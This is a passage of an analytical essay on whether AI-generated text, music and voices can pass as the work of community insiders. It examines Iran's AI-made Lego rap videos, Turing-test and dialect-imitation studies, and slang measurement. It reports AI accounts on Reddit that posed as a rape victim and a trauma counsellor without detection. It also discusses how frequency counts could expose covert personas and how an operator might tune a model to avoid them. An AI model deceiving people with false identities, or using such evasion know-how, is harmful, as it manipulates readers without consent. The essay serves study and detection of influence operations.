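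Some of the symbolism remained Iranian, though an American can miss it and still enjoy the insults. The team told Al Jazeera that green stands for Hussain, the Prophet Muhammad's grandson, and red for his oppressors. According to Tabriz, the videos also use phrases from Iranian state rhetoric and sometimes compare Trump to Pharaoh.

### Praise from listeners, objections from hip-hop

Word In Black, a network of Black-owned news publishers, collected reactions from Threads. One user had been losing faith in hip-hop and loved the new songs. Another called a track a "banger" from "the Iran Lego News crew". A third felt conflicted about a video "allegedly from Iran" and wrote that "it shouldn't be this catchy". Two of the three mention Iran, so they were praising music they believed to be foreign. The article doesn't say who these users are, and three comments picked by a journalist aren't enough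 to tell what most hip-hop fans thought.

Some Americans went further and filmed themselves lip-syncing and dancing to the songs. In the interview *Iran’s Lego team* (Θωμά, 2026), the makers said of these Americans, "They are our friends, and we are proud of them." When the interviewer asked what they disliked about their own government, the makers said they don't discuss such criticisms with "foreign audiences".

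A.D. Carson, a professor of hip-hop at the University of Virginia, told Word In Black that using Lego and hip-hop to cut through political noise was "something to admire". Carson also urged people to be vigilant about such media, even when it's funny, because "the stakes are incredibly high". Both comments are about the videos as political rhetoric, and Carson doesn't say whether the rapping sounds American or is any good.

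The Hip Hop Caucus, an American organisation that campaigns for racial, climate and economic justice, was more critical. Its senior director of storytelling, Brittany Bell Surratt, said that AI tools copy the sound of hip-hop without the experience of Black communities behind it, and that this "extracts from the culture". AllHipHop's *Are AI-LEGO Rap Songs Disrespectful To Hip-Hop?* reports a similar complaint from an unnamed West Coast producer, who thinks the makers borrowed heavily from the region's sound without credit. The writer doesn't settle the question, but notes that hip-hop has always reused earlier music and that some people might think the videos "are speaking louder than a lot of rappers right now".

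Neither objection is that the songs sound wrong. If anything, the producer's complaint suggests that they sound right, since people rarely want credit for a poor imitation. An insider can find an imitation accurate and still think the imitator had no right to make it, so a test with only the question "Do you approve of this?" would mix up the two judgments.

It also isn't obvious who counts as an outsider. Simon Howard, a psychologist at the University of Miami, calls hip-hop a "global language of resistance and identity". Iran has its own rappers, including Toomaj Salehi, so an Iranian can be part of hip-hop without being part of Black America. Howard's description makes the team's choice of rap seem natural, while Surratt objects to a machine producing the style without the life experience behind it.

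### Why the videos found an audience

Narges Bajoghli, an anthropologist who has studied the media of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for almost two decades, credits the videos' cultural fluency to the people who made them. *Everything is Shock and Awesome* (Bajoghli, 2026) argues that older Iranian propagandists used Western idioms with visible effort, while the younger filmmakers grew up with the same internet, films and memes as their audience. As Bajoghli puts it, "You don't appropriate a language you grew up speaking." Many of the younger filmmakers had run social media campaigns for businesses in their spare time. Their elders used to dismiss their work as not serious enough, but targeted killings over the previous eighteen months had removed many of those gatekeepers.

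If that is right, the case is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the makers already had two things Le Page and Tabouret-Keller thought an imitator needs: access to the group and the ability to analyse how it behaves. But Bajoghli describes a generation of filmmakers, and her account doesn't establish how well the ten or so members of this team know American culture. Alimardani gives more of the credit to Iranian institutions that have long studied what Americans know and care about. Fluency in American culture doesn't guarantee effective memes, either. The White House employs people who grew up in America, yet 404 Media judged its gaming memes to be ten years out of date and thought they appealed only to Trump's existing supporters.

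Another explanation is that AI supplied skills the team lacked, though for the pictures it probably helped mainly with speed, letting the team respond to news while people were still talking about it. Ten people would struggle to animate two minutes of film by hand in a day, let alone write and record a song for it. A larger organisation could manage without AI, given more time and money. In 2020 China released *Once Upon a Virus*, a Lego-style film mocking the American response to Covid, years before anyone could generate such a film from a script.

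AI may have removed a bigger obstacle in the music, which was the accent. Listeners can notice a wrong accent within seconds, and with a generated voice, nobody in Tehran had to rap with an American one. AIChief compares the voice in one song to Macklemore, a white rapper from Seattle. The team could have hired a rapper instead, as the Internet Research Agency hired its video bloggers, but probably not for a new song every few days.

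AI tools alone can't explain the videos' success, because many other people had the same tools. Lesser says that Iran had long used AI on foreign audiences without much success before these videos. Al Jazeera names other Iranian accounts that made Lego-style videos, such as PersiaBoi and Southern Punk, but gives no audience figures for them. If their audiences were much smaller, that would suggest that this team's writing or promotion made the difference.

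The third explanation is that viewers already agreed. 404 Media cites a Pew poll in which 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war. Many were also angry about Gaza or the Epstein files. Bajoghli emphasises the makers' fluency, but she also thinks Gaza had prepared the audience, and says the propagandists "walked into a house that was already furnished". Lesser describes how the team courted particular groups of Americans. One video shows an Iranian talking to an anti-Trump liberal in Portland and refers to Black Lives Matter protests. The team has also used rainbow imagery, although Iran's government is hostile to gay people.

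Agreement with the videos' message must have helped them spread, but it can't be sufficient, because Iran's covert personas also attacked the war and hardly anyone responded to them. A funny song gives people a reason to share a message that they would scroll past as a plain post. Sharing doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, though. RTÉ's *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons* distinguishes attention from persuasion and argues that people shared the clips because they were strange and funny. McNeil writes that the clips' influence is unclear.

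Tabriz describes a Lego-style video by opponents of the Iranian government, in which ordinary Iranians drag away the country's new leader and the speaker of its parliament. If such videos spread as widely among Americans as the pro-government ones, that would suggest the format explains more of the success, whereas a flop by equally well-made videos would point to the message or the promotion. Tabriz doesn't report how many people watched the opposition video.

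### Before and after the switch to AI

The closest thing to a comparison is between the team's own earlier and later videos. In June 2025 it posted Persian videos with human presenters, which few people watched. Nine months later, tens of millions of people watched its English videos with AI animation and rap. Both sets came from the same outlet and were about a war with Israel, and at least one person seems to have worked on both.

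Several changes besides the use of AI could have raised the number of viewers, so the whole difference should not be attributed to AI. The team switched from Persian to English, which has many times more speakers. It also replaced commentary with comedy, added music and opened accounts on more platforms. Russian state media promoted the first English video. The second war involved the United States from its first day, so Americans had more reason to care.

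A narrower comparison, between two kinds of post on the team's Telegram channel, would be more useful. According to RRM Canada, the team still posts there in Persian, and mixes Lego-style clips with videos by human presenters. The language and most of the audience would be the same for both, so comparing their views would show what the animation adds for Iranians. It would not show whether a model can write a diss track that Americans like.

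### An openly Iranian rapper

The makers told the Associated Press that they were Iranians working inside Iran, so they weren't trying to pass as Americans. When the British channel GB News shared one of the videos on TikTok, it labelled the clip Iranian state propaganda, and many people still watched it. Some viewers of unlabelled copies may have assumed that an American had made them, but view counts don't show how many. The usual listening tests of AI music wouldn't show this either, because listeners judge whether a machine made a song, not where its author comes from. The videos show that outsiders can openly borrow a genre and win an audience with it, but they don't test whether outsiders can pass as insiders.

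Marc Owen Jones, who researches media at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Al Jazeera that the videos' themes would have resonated even more with Western audiences if they hadn't come from Iran. That would give a future team a reason to hide its nationality. It could release the same songs under the name of an invented rapper from Los Angeles, but fans would expect to find earlier recordings, live shows and people who had worked with the rapper. A phrase like "the stolen Blacks" might then make them doubt where the rapper was from.

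Posing as American would also defeat one of the team's aims, because viewers who thought the videos were American would have no reason to rethink their view of Iran. The team's representative told The Verge that Western viewers are at first surprised that such work comes from Iran, and that their misconceptions about the country then start to shift, which is what the team wants.

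## Experiments in which people judge generated text, music and voices

Researchers couldn't tell from view counts where people thought the Lego rapper came from, but they can ask in an experiment. In most experiments so far, they have asked judges whether a person or a machine produced the words or sounds. For a covert persona to work, readers must also believe that its author belongs to their community, and only a few studies come close to testing that.

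### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds of the game with 284 people, of whom 126 were students at the University of California San Diego and the rest came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Judges had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side.

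In some games, the researchers told the language model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it had the persona and in 36 per cent when it didn't. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. For ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, the figure was 23 per cent. A judge who couldn't tell the human from the machine would pick the machine half the time, so GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed more human to these judges than the humans did.

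GPT-4.5's success rate doubled with the persona, which also changed the model's supposed age, temperament and interests along with its vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slang. Introversion may have helped too, since someone who says little has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMa-3.1's result was unchanged, so the extra ten minutes apparently gave judges little help against it. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.5 had, but the judges and the length of the chats were also different, so the two figures don't show which model imitates people better.

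Familiarity with chatbots didn't seem to help the judges in the original test. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between people's accuracy and their age, how much they said they knew about language models, or how often they used chatbots, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations to test language models as judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models judged one another after talking in mixed groups, a setting more like a comment thread. The people sometimes mistook models for humans there too.

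### Why passing as human is not enough

The staff of the Internet Research Agency were human, so they would have passed a Turing test. Their broken English might even have helped. Dolan reports that judges in Jones and Bergen's study tended to pick as the human the partner who made small typing errors or didn't know something.

Admitting ignorance can make a persona seem human but less convincing as a local. If a reader in Belfast asks a persona which bus it took to school and it answers "no idea tbh", the reader will probably believe that a person wrote this, but may doubt that the person went to school in Belfast. Conversely, a judge may recognise a chatbot because it replies too politely, while finding nothing wrong with its slang.

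The San Diego students were slightly better judges than the people recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students shared more knowledge, such as details of the campus, that they could use to test each other. If so, they were using shibboleths to detect a machine. But the difference was small, and the students may have differed from the online participants in other ways.

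### Finnish judges and colloquial Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in which the judges and the human respondents shared a language and a country. In May 2026 they had people in Finland question GPT-5.2 in Finnish. They expected the model to fail, partly because models learn from much less Finnish text than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In an earlier study by Segersven and colleagues, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

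Thirty-six people completed the experiment. Each wrote questions and received two answers, one from another participant and one from the model, for at least three rounds. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a suitable persona prompt. The resulting prompt described a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who used everyday expressions, incomplete sentences and some sarcasm. The software also sent the model the length of the human's answer, so that length wouldn't reveal which answer was generated.

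At the end, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The researchers scored this with an identification ratio, the number of correct answers minus wrong ones, divided by all answers. A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and guessing would produce 0. Here it was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03.

The researchers decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' score didn't differ significantly from guessing, which is easier to achieve in a small study. With 36 games and scores this varied, the results are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. At 0.36, judges would be right roughly twice as often as wrong.

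The judges explained their choice after every round, and their explanations are more informative than the total. The researchers sorted the 178 explanations by the kind of clue the judge used.

| Main clue | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| A personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
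| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. In 23 rounds they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, and took one answer for the human's because it lacked a comma and used "mee", a colloquial verb form. The other answer, in more standard Finnish, recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen.

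Segersven and Henttonen point out that in earlier games between humans, language had been the most accurate clue, because outsiders used the local style clumsily. GPT-5.2 evidently wrote colloquial Finnish well enough to avoid this. But the real Finns may also have helped the model by writing more formally than they would to a friend, since they were taking part in a university study. If so, the judges' mistake was to expect other Finns to sound more colloquial than they did.

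This is some of the best available evidence that a model can handle a community's idiom without much help, but the judges weren't testing whether it could pass as a Finn. They were looking for a machine and thought machines write formally. If they had been looking for a foreigner, they might have been more suspicious of slang. Finns are also a very broad community, and the judges could have asked harder questions if the model had posed as someone from a particular suburb.

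### Narrower groups and people who know you

Models may be worse at imitating a group whose members share an activity. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas but fell short when the climbers asked about physical experience. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila) reports that the model convincingly reproduced the jargon and facts of climbing, but not climbers' fear or the discipline of training. This was a pilot with a model from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The difference is still plausible, because climbers publish plenty of route descriptions but may rarely explain to each other what fear feels like.

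It's harder still to imitate one particular person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues acted as judges. When choosing between the real author and the system, they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When choosing between the system and a friend imitating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Chance could easily explain both results.

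Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which models used a volunteer's old messages to imitate that person. The imitations failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Most readers of an influence operation's posts are strangers to the persona, so they can't test it on shared memories. Real newcomers to an online community have no shared past with its members either.

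### How speakers rate a model's version of their dialect

The largest studies of insiders' reactions are about African American English, the dialect Carla in Camden had partly learned, which has its own grammatical rules. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots should use the dialect with people who speak it, so they often asked about accuracy and also about trust or preference, which are separate judgments, as with the Lego raps.

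*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on accuracy. The researchers showed three models a few authentic examples of African American English, then asked them to continue the beginnings of real interview answers and tweets in the dialect. Black American raters read either the real continuation or a generated one, without knowing which it was. There were 228 raters in all, some of whom judged texts in standard English instead. They rated their agreement with statements about each text from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

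| Writer of the continuation | "Sounds Black", interviews | "Sounds Black", tweets | "Mocking", interviews | "Mocking", tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original speaker or author | 0.39 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.01 | 0.79 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.85 | 0.22 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | 0.37 | −0.74 | −0.20 |

The column headings shorten the statements, so "Sounds Black" stands for "The text sounds like something a Black American would say." All three models scored higher on that statement than the real people, though only GPT-4o mini's lead was statistically significant for both interviews and tweets. On average, raters disagreed with the statement when judging the real tweets.

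The models' advantage probably comes from using more of the dialect. Black Americans don't use dialect features in every sentence, so a short piece of real speech may contain none. A model told to write in the dialect can put some into every reply. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers might find this excessive. In one continuation, Mixtral wrote "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up", and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black speech. Raters also found Llama 3's tweets significantly more mocking than the real ones.

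These ratings count against the earlier prediction that restrained imitations pass more often than colourful ones, at least when judges read one short text at a time. The prediction may still hold for an account with hundreds of posts, where a caricature is easier to notice. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may overdo the dialect less.

### Accuracy and permission

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) examines how a chatbot's dialect affects the people it talks to. The study recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, the vocabulary associated with LGBTQ communities and drag performers. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. One assistant offered suggestions in standard American English, and another offered them in African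 American English or queer slang, whichever the participant spoke. Participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their memory.

GPT-4 had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the right variety. About 80 per cent of the African American English speakers and 83 per cent of the queer slang speakers thought the assistant was using their variety successfully, going by the numbers the researchers kept for their main analysis. Participants knew that the assistant was a machine, and checkers had already removed the least convincing phrases, so these figures only resemble pass rates.

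Speakers of African American English moderately preferred the standard English assistant. They also trusted it slightly more, by 0.19 standard deviations, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. Speakers of queer slang had no clear preference. They felt a slightly stronger personal connection with the assistant that used slang, but found it slightly more frustrating.

Participants could dislike the same assistant for different reasons. One said that its use of African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural", a complaint about accuracy that a better model could address. Another disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if its programmer wasn't Black, and would presumably object even to a perfect imitation, much as the Hip Hop Caucus objected to AI-generated rap. A queer participant complained that real users of the slang "don't talk like that constantly".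 This fits the prediction that imitators give themselves away by how often they use slang, although the participants were choosing an assistant, not looking for an impostor.

In *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch, Paek and colleagues had three models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations with low, medium or high levels of African American English. Twelve students who regularly spoke the dialect rated the results. Standard English got the best scores for every quality they measured, including trustworthiness and similarity to the rater. The high level did worst. At that level the models respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn, which the researchers think came across as exaggerated and offensive.

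The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged Black woman, but several raters also commented that most of them sounded like a young man. A persona written by a model can therefore use the right dialect and still sound like someone of the wrong age and sex.

Low scores for trust or preference don't mean that a covert persona would fail. People expect a chatbot to use standard English, especially when they ask it for facts. In a survey of 104 Black Americans by Sandoval and colleagues, many wanted standard English in professional email but were more open to the dialect in text messages, and generally wanted to choose for themselves. Someone who thinks they're reading a neighbour's post doesn't ask whether a machine should be allowed to talk that way. If someone later exposed the operation, readers might ask that question and be angrier because the imitation had been good.

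### False identities on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on Reddit's r/changemyview forum. Unlike people in a laboratory, the forum's users didn't know that researchers wanted their judgment. The forum has about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

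The models' accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. The researchers reported that, by this measure, the accounts were more persuasive than nearly all of the forum's human users. A version of the model they called "community aligned" ranked in the 88th percentile, below a generic version in the 98th. If the alignment made the comments sound more like those of regular members, it didn't make them more persuasive.

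Some of the accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments extra weight. The forum's moderators said these accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Apparently nobody had exposed the accounts before then, although some readers may have privately doubted them.

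This is strong evidence that a model's comments can go undetected for months among attentive readers who reply to them, but much weaker evidence that a model can pass as a member of a particular group. Nobody knows how many of the readers were Black or had survived rape, and so could have judged these personas as insiders. The forum also invites unusual opinions, so a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter wouldn't have seemed out of place there. No human writers used the same false identities for comparison, so we can't tell how much the identities contributed to the deltas and how much the arguments did.

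The experiment caused an outcry when it became public in April 2025. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called it "improper and highly unethical". Reddit also said it was making formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that the experiment was among the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. She objected mainly that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent.

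The University of Melbourne article *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Pursuit) adds that the ethics board at the researchers' university had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers went further. The moderators also disputed that the deception was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

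The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, but they decided not to publish the results. The university said it would investigate. The researchers' defence is partly reasonable, since people who know they are in a test probably read more suspiciously than they would at home. But the choice of false identities made the harm worse, because a rape survivor who confided in one of these accounts would have been confiding in a program without knowing it.

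### Songs that listeners can't place

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three pieces of music and decide which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that commissioned the survey, announced that 97 per cent of people "can't tell the difference". Many news reports repeated the figure, but it is less clear than it sounds.

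The three pieces were all rock music. Two came from AI software and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Someone who tossed a coin for each clip would label all three correctly 12.5 per cent of the time. If success meant labelling all three correctly, the 3 per cent who succeeded were far fewer than guessing would produce. Either the clips misled people, perhaps because an old recording sounded strange to them, or many listeners answered that they didn't know. On this scoring, the 97 per cent would also include people who got two right. O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, also warns that the headline figure gives an incomplete picture.

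The figure also combines rock fans with people who never listen to rock, so it can't show whether fans do better. Fans might notice a guitar sound that doesn't belong to the period, but they might also just recognise the Juicy Lucy record, which wouldn't show that they can detect AI music. A fairer test would use new songs by little-known bands and compare fans of the genre with other listeners.

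AI-generated songs have also found paying audiences. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that AI music was topping charts and that some of Spotify's most-streamed artists were AI projects. A place in a genre chart suggests that some fans of the genre like the song, but it doesn't show that they took the singer for a member of their scene, because they may know that a machine made it or not care. Stream counts also include playlists left running with nobody listening.

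### Voices in conversation

Listeners seem to do better at recognising machines that talk. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken version of the Turing test, asked people to judge recorded dialogues. Listeners correctly identified 84 per cent of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but some of that success came from a general tendency to suspect a machine, since they also misjudged about 30 per cent of the dialogues between two people. Nine AI models judged the same material and averaged 45 per cent accuracy across all types of dialogue, compared with 73 per cent for people.

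The contrast with music makes sense because the maker of a song can generate twenty versions and publish the best, while a machine in conversation has to answer at once. An operation with a generated voice can therefore avoid much of the risk by using only recordings.

Listeners in the spoken test judged whether a machine was talking, not where the speaker grew up. Finch and colleagues came closer to testing accent. They cloned a Black American woman's voice from a short interview clip, used it for their chatbots, and had eight speakers of African American English rate the results. The cloned voice reading standard English scored better on every general quality than a standard American voice reading the same words. A little dialect also worked well in some respects, but heavy dialect lowered most scores.

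The raters therefore liked a familiar accent even though they had disliked the dialect in writing. But when asked whether the voice sounded like the middle-aged Black woman it was supposed to be, they rated it only slightly above neutral on average, and the speech became less clear as the amount of dialect increased. The researchers think these problems arose because the speech software was trained mainly on standard American voices.

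A regional accent in Britain or Ireland would be a harder test, because local listeners have shown some skill at catching human mimics. The volunteers who judged faked Belfast and Glasgow accents could judge cloned ones in the same way. If natives did no better than outsiders at detecting the clones, cloning would have removed the advantage they had in detecting human mimics.

### No foreign operators at the keyboard

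None of these researchers asked foreigners to pose as locals, once with a model and once without, and then had locals pick out the impostors. That comparison would directly measure how much the model helps foreigners pass. The existing studies include parts of it, but under different conditions.

Two decades of imitation games between people have tested how well outsiders can pass without help. In one version that Segersven and Mannila describe, Scots try to tell fellow Scots from English people pretending to be Scottish. The Finnish Turing test uses the same format to test a model working alone. Language was the judges' best clue for spotting human outsiders but their worst for spotting GPT-5.2. This suggests that a model might help an outsider a great deal with idiom, although the judges in the Turing test were watching for stiff, formal writing because they expected a machine. They might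 catch other mistakes if they were told to expect a foreigner.

It is also unclear how an outsider and a model perform together. The outsider can supply information the model lacks, such as news of that morning's bus strike, and can discard drafts that seem wrong. But the outsider may discard a good draft, because recognising good Belfast idiom takes some of the same knowledge as writing it. Testing the model alone would also miss mistakes the outsider adds, as may have happened with the "MP" post.

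The judges in these studies mostly saw a few answers, a short conversation or a single clip. Such small samples favour an imitator whose mistakes, like the speech habits of Labov's lames, show up only when someone counts how often each feature occurs. The Reddit accounts lasted for months, but their readers came across one comment at a time and had no reason to read the rest.

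## Measurements of how well models produce slang and dialect

Researchers can find habits that judges miss in a single post by comparing a collection of text written by members of a community with text of the same kind produced by a model. The topics need to match as closely as possible, because if the members wrote about football and the model about rents, most of the difference in vocabulary would come from the subject.

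### Four ways to compare texts

The simplest way to compare a model's writing with people's is to count words. If people in Belfast use "wee" in 3 posts out of 100 and a model uses it in 30, the model overuses it. Grammatical constructions are harder to count because software has to recognise them from the surrounding words, as with a missing "is", and it sometimes makes mistakes.

Researchers can also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. They train it on some of the members' texts and some of the model's, then test it on new ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A score well above that means the two sets differ, but the difference may be trivial, such as the number of commas.

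An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how much the texts differ in meaning. It is a poor measure of idiom, since "That's our bins not lifted again, so it is" and "The council has missed our bins again" mean nearly the same thing, though only the first is in dialect.

### Correct grammar at the wrong rates

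*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compares how often seven grammatical features of African American English appear in real tweets and in tweets that three models wrote when asked to use the dialect. The roughly 110,000 real tweets were mostly from 2013, and their wording suggested that the writers used the dialect. The table gives the number of uses per 10,000 sentences for five of the features.

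| Feature | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 116 | 881 | 202 |
| Double negatives | 250 | 205 | 267 | 72 |
| Leaving out "is" or "are" | 255 | 255 | 254 | 98 |
| "Be" for a habit ("He be doing too much") | 44 | 88 | 4 | 36 |
| "Done" for a completed action ("I done lost my wallet") | 14 | 3 | 66 | 13 |

Llama 3 used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, but used "be" for habitual actions only about a tenth as often. A model can therefore exaggerate one feature of a dialect while nearly omitting another. When the researchers asked for long interviews instead of tweets, all three models used double negatives and habitual "be" less often than real speakers did.

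GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 left out "is" and "are" almost exactly as often as people did, but in different places. In the tweets, people often left the verb out after "he" and "she", which neither model ever did. An overall count doesn't show whether words are used or left out in the right places, so the Internet Research Agency's normal number of grammatical articles didn't prove that its staff used them correctly.

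The figures for rare features are uncertain. The software that looked for habitual "be" correctly classified 99 per cent of the sentences in a hand-checked sample, but people use the feature in fewer than 1 sentence in 200, so its mistakes could outnumber the real cases. The count of "ain't" is more reliable because the software only has to find a word. The models also wrote 250 tweets per request, which may have made the tweets more alike.

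A model can use a dialect feature correctly in every post but still use it too often across an account. As an invented example, suppose young people in Belfast use a tag such as "so it is" or "so she can" in 8 per cent of their posts, and a model imitating them uses one, always correctly, in 45 per cent. In ten posts, a member would use the tag less than once on average, and the model would use it four or five times. If posts are independent, 73 per cent of the model's accounts would have the tag in at least four of ten posts, compared with 0.6 per cent of members' accounts.

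One of these posts alone gives a reader no reason for suspicion, but the account looks odd to anyone who opens its profile. Still, about 6 in every 1,000 real locals would reach four tags by chance, and more would if some locals especially like the tag. A high count justifies a closer look at an account, but it doesn't prove that an outsider runs it. The operator could ask the model to use fewer tags, but would first have to know how often members use them. Correcting any other feature would also require knowing how often members use it.

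### Recognising slang and using it

A person can understand slang without being able to use it convincingly. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, tested both abilities in the same models. They took 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, each with a term, a definition and an example sentence, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 generate 58,197 entries of the same kind. In some runs the model had to find a term for a definition from the dictionary, and in others it could choose any meaning.

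GPT-4o recognised slang very well. It picked the right term from four options 96 per cent of the time when given a definition and a sentence with a gap, and the right definition 99 per cent of the time when given a term in a sentence. On slang from film subtitles, it scored 97 and 91 per cent respectively. The small version of Llama 3 scored between 84 and 93 per cent on these tests. The models may have seen many of the dictionary's entries in training, since it is online.

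The slang that the models produced differed from people's. The dictionary has a fairly even mix of new words and old words with new meanings, whereas both models strongly favoured new words. When GPT-4o could choose the meaning, its new words had an average of 2.6 parts ("backwash" has two), compared with 2.0 for people's. When it gave an existing word a new meaning, that meaning tended to be further from the usual one than in people's slang, and the distance varied less. Sex, money and swearing featured heavily in people's slang, while GPT-4o's was mostly about energy, excitement, laughter and surprise.

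However, Wu and Sun asked for novel slang, which encourages a model to invent words, whereas an operator would want words that members already use. The dictionary sample also includes each term only once, so the comparison can't show whether a model uses "dude" too often. The study is better evidence about what the models treat as typical slang than about how they would write a post.

Filling a gap in a sentence is closer to ordinary writing. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models this way on 377 slang expressions from Australian and Indian English, such as the Indian "prepone" (to bring a meeting forward). Given four options, the models chose the missing expression 49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Without options, they produced it only 2 per cent of the time, or 4 per cent when the prompt asked for slang from the right country.

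That gap exaggerates the models' weakness, because the researchers counted only the exact expression as correct, and an Australian could use many others to complain about the price of a concert ticket. Native speakers examined 120 of the worst answers from one of the better models. Many kept some of the meaning or tone but used a word that isn't specific to any place. That might be enough for an operator, since a bland post can still pass. The largest of these models had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the scores are weak evidence about leading models.

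Extremist forums are a harder test because their members use some terms to exclude or mislead outsiders. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from the misogynist forum Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Experts on the groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum. For each word, the experts considered whether its use in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the user belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

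The researchers then had seven models make the same decisions and scored each model with F1, which combines the share of flagged words that were correct and the share of correct words that the model flagged. The best model, Llama 3.3, scored 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront. Incels users build many words from the same few parts, such as "maxx" in "looksmaxx", which means to improve one's looks. Without the words built from the seven most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0 per cent.

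Llama 3.3 also wrote definitions, which the experts checked. It defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms correctly with no examples of use, and 90.3 per cent with fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. For Stormfront it reached only 73.5 per cent with ten posts, probably because the forum uses more acronyms and symbols, which context doesn't explain. For example, it expanded the Ku Klux Klan acronym "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount".

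Understanding slang helps outsiders even if they can't produce it, because they have to know what a reply means before answering it. But de Kock and colleagues didn't ask the models to write posts, and a correct definition doesn't show how often members use a word, whom they use it with, or when they mean it as a joke.

### Text written under an identity prompt

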